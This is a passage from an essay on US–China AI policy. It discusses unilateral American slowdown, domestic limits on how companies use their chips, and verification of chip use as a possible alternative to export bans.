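The United States might also act alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. Slower American progress would give Chinese developers less to copy, so the American lead might shrink without disappearing. A limit on how companies use their chips could start as domestic law. An American regulator could accept much of the evidence that a Chinese inspector would have to reject, including Google's own attestations, because it could prosecute the company for lying.

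Friedman would begin with narrower international steps that governments could reverse: advance notifications, limited visits to declared civilian data centres, and relief from export controls in return for compliance. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that verifying how chips are used could replace blanket export bans, letting American companies sell more chips while Washington kept the chips out of military projects. China may be losing interest in that exchange. Bessent said in November that it had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own.
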